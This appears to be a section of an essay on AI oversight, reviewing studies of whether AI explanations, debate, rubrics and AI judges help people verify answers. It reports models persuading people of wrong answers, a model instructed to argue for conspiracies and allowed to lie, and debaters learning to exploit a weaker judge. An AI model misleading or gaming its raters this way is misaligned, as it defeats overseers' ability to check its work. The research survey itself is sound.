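A model can also label a claim true or false and explain the label. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 crowdworkers in five groups. Each person judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia. A third saw the claims with explanations from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

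The explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 74%. The passages raised it to 73%, and people took more than twice as long with them. But people would have done slightly better by copying ChatGPT's verdict every time. The table separates the claims that ChatGPT judged correctly from those it got wrong. The last column treats agreeing with ChatGPT's verdict as accepting an answer, and is calculated from the average rates.

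| What people saw with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than if they had seen nothing. Showing them arguments for both sides largely prevented this, but made them do worse when ChatGPT's verdict was right. Their d′, which measures how well they could tell right verdicts from wrong ones, hardly changed, so the second argument seems only to have made them less inclined to accept the verdict. With only 16 people in each group, small differences in d′ could easily be due to chance.

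On these figures, explanations lead to more correct judgements than passages only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. That threshold would rise if the model's remaining errors became more convincing. When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. In Wen and colleagues' study, training removed many of the model's contradictions, but its explanations still supported wrong answers, so raters can't rely on contradictions to spot errors.

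### Evidence and persuasion

Help is evidence to the extent that it would have been different if the answer had been different. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

Odds that the answer is wrong, after help = odds before × P(this help | wrong) / P(this help | right)

In the example with 100 programs, the odds of a serious bug are 1 to 4. The critic reports a bug in 75% of flawed programs and 20% of sound ones, so a report multiplies the odds by 3.75. If the rater's own check reduces the 20% to 5% and leaves the 75% unchanged, a report that survives the check multiplies the odds by 15. But if a model can write an equally good argument whether the answer is right or wrong, the argument multiplies the odds by 1 and shouldn't change the rater's mind.

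People change their minds in response to such arguments. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The model shifted average belief substantially in whichever direction it argued, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated it as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy. However, arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments.

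Evidence helps a rater more when the model can't easily produce it for a false claim. Examples are a test that a program fails and a quotation that software has matched to its source. The rater still has to look at the evidence, and a model can mislead with genuine quotations by leaving out the sentence that follows.

### Setting two models against each other

An audience member at Leike's talk described getting two physicists to argue as a way to judge their claims about quantum gravity without understanding them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the same method for AI in 2018. In a debate, two models defend different answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, which would give the debater defending the truth an advantage.

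Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, a model assigned to argue for one answer, which is wrong half the time. An ordinary chatbot answer is more like the adviser's argument than a debate, because nobody argues against it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The debaters had the full story, and a program marked which of their quotations appeared in it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged claims about the disease. The debaters could cite reference sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments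 on little-known technologies, such as supersonic aircraft. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no sources to quote.

| Judges' accuracy | Before or without an adviser | After one adviser | Before or without a debate | After a debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% | 60% | 63% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% | 49% | 41% | 58% |

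Judges did better after a debate in all three experiments. Accuracy was highest when software had verified the quotations and lowest when judges had only the debaters' word. This is consistent with evidence mattering more than argument, but the experiments also differed in their topics, models and judges.

The result from Carro and colleagues is the least secure. The percentages imply that 92 people judged a debate and 80 heard a single adviser. The debate group started ten points lower, and below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. The difference between the final scores, 58% and 49%, could be due to chance.

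In Rahman and colleagues' study, 75% of judges who started with the wrong answer switched when a single adviser argued for the right one, but 51% of those who started with the right answer switched when the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judges could tell good advice from bad, but not well enough to benefit from an adviser who was wrong half the time. Among people with mainstream views, a single adviser turned a right answer into a wrong one in 23% of sessions, compared with 9% for debate.

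Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments at a time and using the one that another model rated most persuasive. This made AI judges less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate with a debate, because the extra persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. If this holds for people too, competition between models could partly offset the tendency of training to make wrong answers convincing.

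After a debate, judges were more often correct when they were highly confident. Carro and colleagues found that 75% of judgements with a confidence rating of at least 85 out of 100 were correct, compared with 61% of all judgements, but only 28% of judgements met that threshold. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve their accuracy.

In all three experiments, one answer was right and the other was wrong. In RLHF, both answers may be wrong, but a debate between them would still produce a winner unless the debaters could argue that neither is acceptable.

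### Writing the criteria down

Rubrics also help by listing what the rater should look for. A developer can ask whether a history of a port town gives the right founding date, explains why the harbour declined and cites its sources, rather than whether it is good. These narrower questions make the rater less likely to be swayed by the prose.

But somebody has to think of the criteria, which requires recall rather than recognition. A person who would recognise a good history may not be able to list in advance everything that makes one good.

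AI models have a similar problem. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (August 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues gave models short lists of words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fitted. The researchers scored both tasks using F1, which penalises wrong inclusions as well as omissions and gives 1 for a perfect result. As model size increased from 3 to 72 billion parameters, scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

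The consequences were worse for code. Models that were fairly good at judging whether a program was correct wrote sets of tests that accepted only 19–42% of correct programs, because the tests checked for things the task didn't require. A rubric can similarly penalise a good answer for taking an approach the rubric's author didn't think of.

Omissions are also hard to spot in review. When the researchers planted errors in lists of acceptable answers, models noticed wrong additions six to seven times as often as missing items. To notice a missing item, a reviewer has to think of it without seeing it on the page.

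These results apply to models that write the list without reasoning first. Reasoning almost eliminated the gap for GPT-5.1 on the word lists, but it did not reliably fix the tests for code. Models also scored about 0.99 when they could write the rule as a short program instead of listing the words, but no such rule defines a good history of a port town.

Chen and colleagues partly solved this by discarding any set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct. The sets that passed this check wrongly rejected at most about 5% of correct programs, down from 58–92%, but only 5–39% of the sets remained. A developer could check a rubric against a few excellent answers in the same way. Reading those answers before writing the rubric should also help, because its author could then recognise some of the criteria instead of recalling them all.

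### Do AI judges escape these weaknesses?

AI judges don't get tired, and they can read a long document in seconds. They may also recognise facts that they can't recall. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. All eight learned to confirm the right answer before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers declined much faster than their ability to confirm them.

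Davidson and colleagues then changed the facts and continued training on the new versions. When asked for the cure, the models gave the new name. But when asked whether each name was correct, they answered yes to both the old and the new. The training had not included any sign that the old answer was now wrong. Similarly, a person may find a claim familiar but not remember that it has been corrected. An AI judge with this weakness could approve an outdated answer that it would not write.

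AI judges also find errors harder to detect when a stronger model wrote the answer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions to more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Judges were more likely to accept correct solutions when the problem was easy. Their ability to reject wrong solutions depended more on which model had written them. When a strong model had written the solutions, replacing a weak judge with a stronger one sometimes helped little. This matters for oversight because the model in training may be as strong as any judge available.

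Like people, AI judges can be swayed by fluent reasoning. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked AI judges to assess a small model's answers to 500 factual questions. Only 23% of the answers were correct. The judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning behind it. The table shows results for three of the judges, with rates calculated from the published percentages.

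| Judge | Correct answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | d′, without → with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.0 → 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 1.5 → 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.9 → 1.6 |

When shown the reasoning, DeepSeek and Claude accepted far fewer wrong answers, and Tu and colleagues conclude from this that strong judges can partly use the reasoning as evidence. But both judges also rejected many more correct answers, and their d′ did not rise. On these questions, the reasoning seems mainly to have made the strong judges stricter and the weak judge more lenient. Being stricter led to more correct verdicts because most of the answers were wrong.

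A model that checks its own work is likely to repeat its own mistakes. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six fairly small models on questions about medical images. When the models judged their own wrong answers, they accepted 71% of them. When all six judged the same set of wrong answers, the odds that a model would accept an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had made the error itself. Having the model solve the problem again without seeing its first answer didn't help much, because it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

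A narrower check worked somewhat better. The researchers had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative. A fresh copy of the model then reported that detail from the image without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also led it to reject 12% of the correct ones. The check helps because its result can contradict the answer, just as a failing test can show that a program is wrong.

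Using several judges can help, but only if they don't all make the same mistakes, as with repeated choices by one rater. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined many AI judges and reward models. Giving more weight to those they estimated to be more accurate selected correct answers more often than a simple average did. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64% when the judges were drawn from five different models, but did not help when they were all copies of one model.

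Debate helped AI judges less consistently than people. When the judges weren't told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training models to win debates judged by a weaker AI improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

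AI judges do worst where people also struggle. On TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety proposals, the best model originally matched researchers' preferences 60% of the time. When Sarah Wang reran it with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, random choices would usually score between 40% and 60%, so a score slightly below chance doesn't show that a model tends to pick worse proposals. But the results do suggest that the newer models' better general ability has not improved their judgement on this task.
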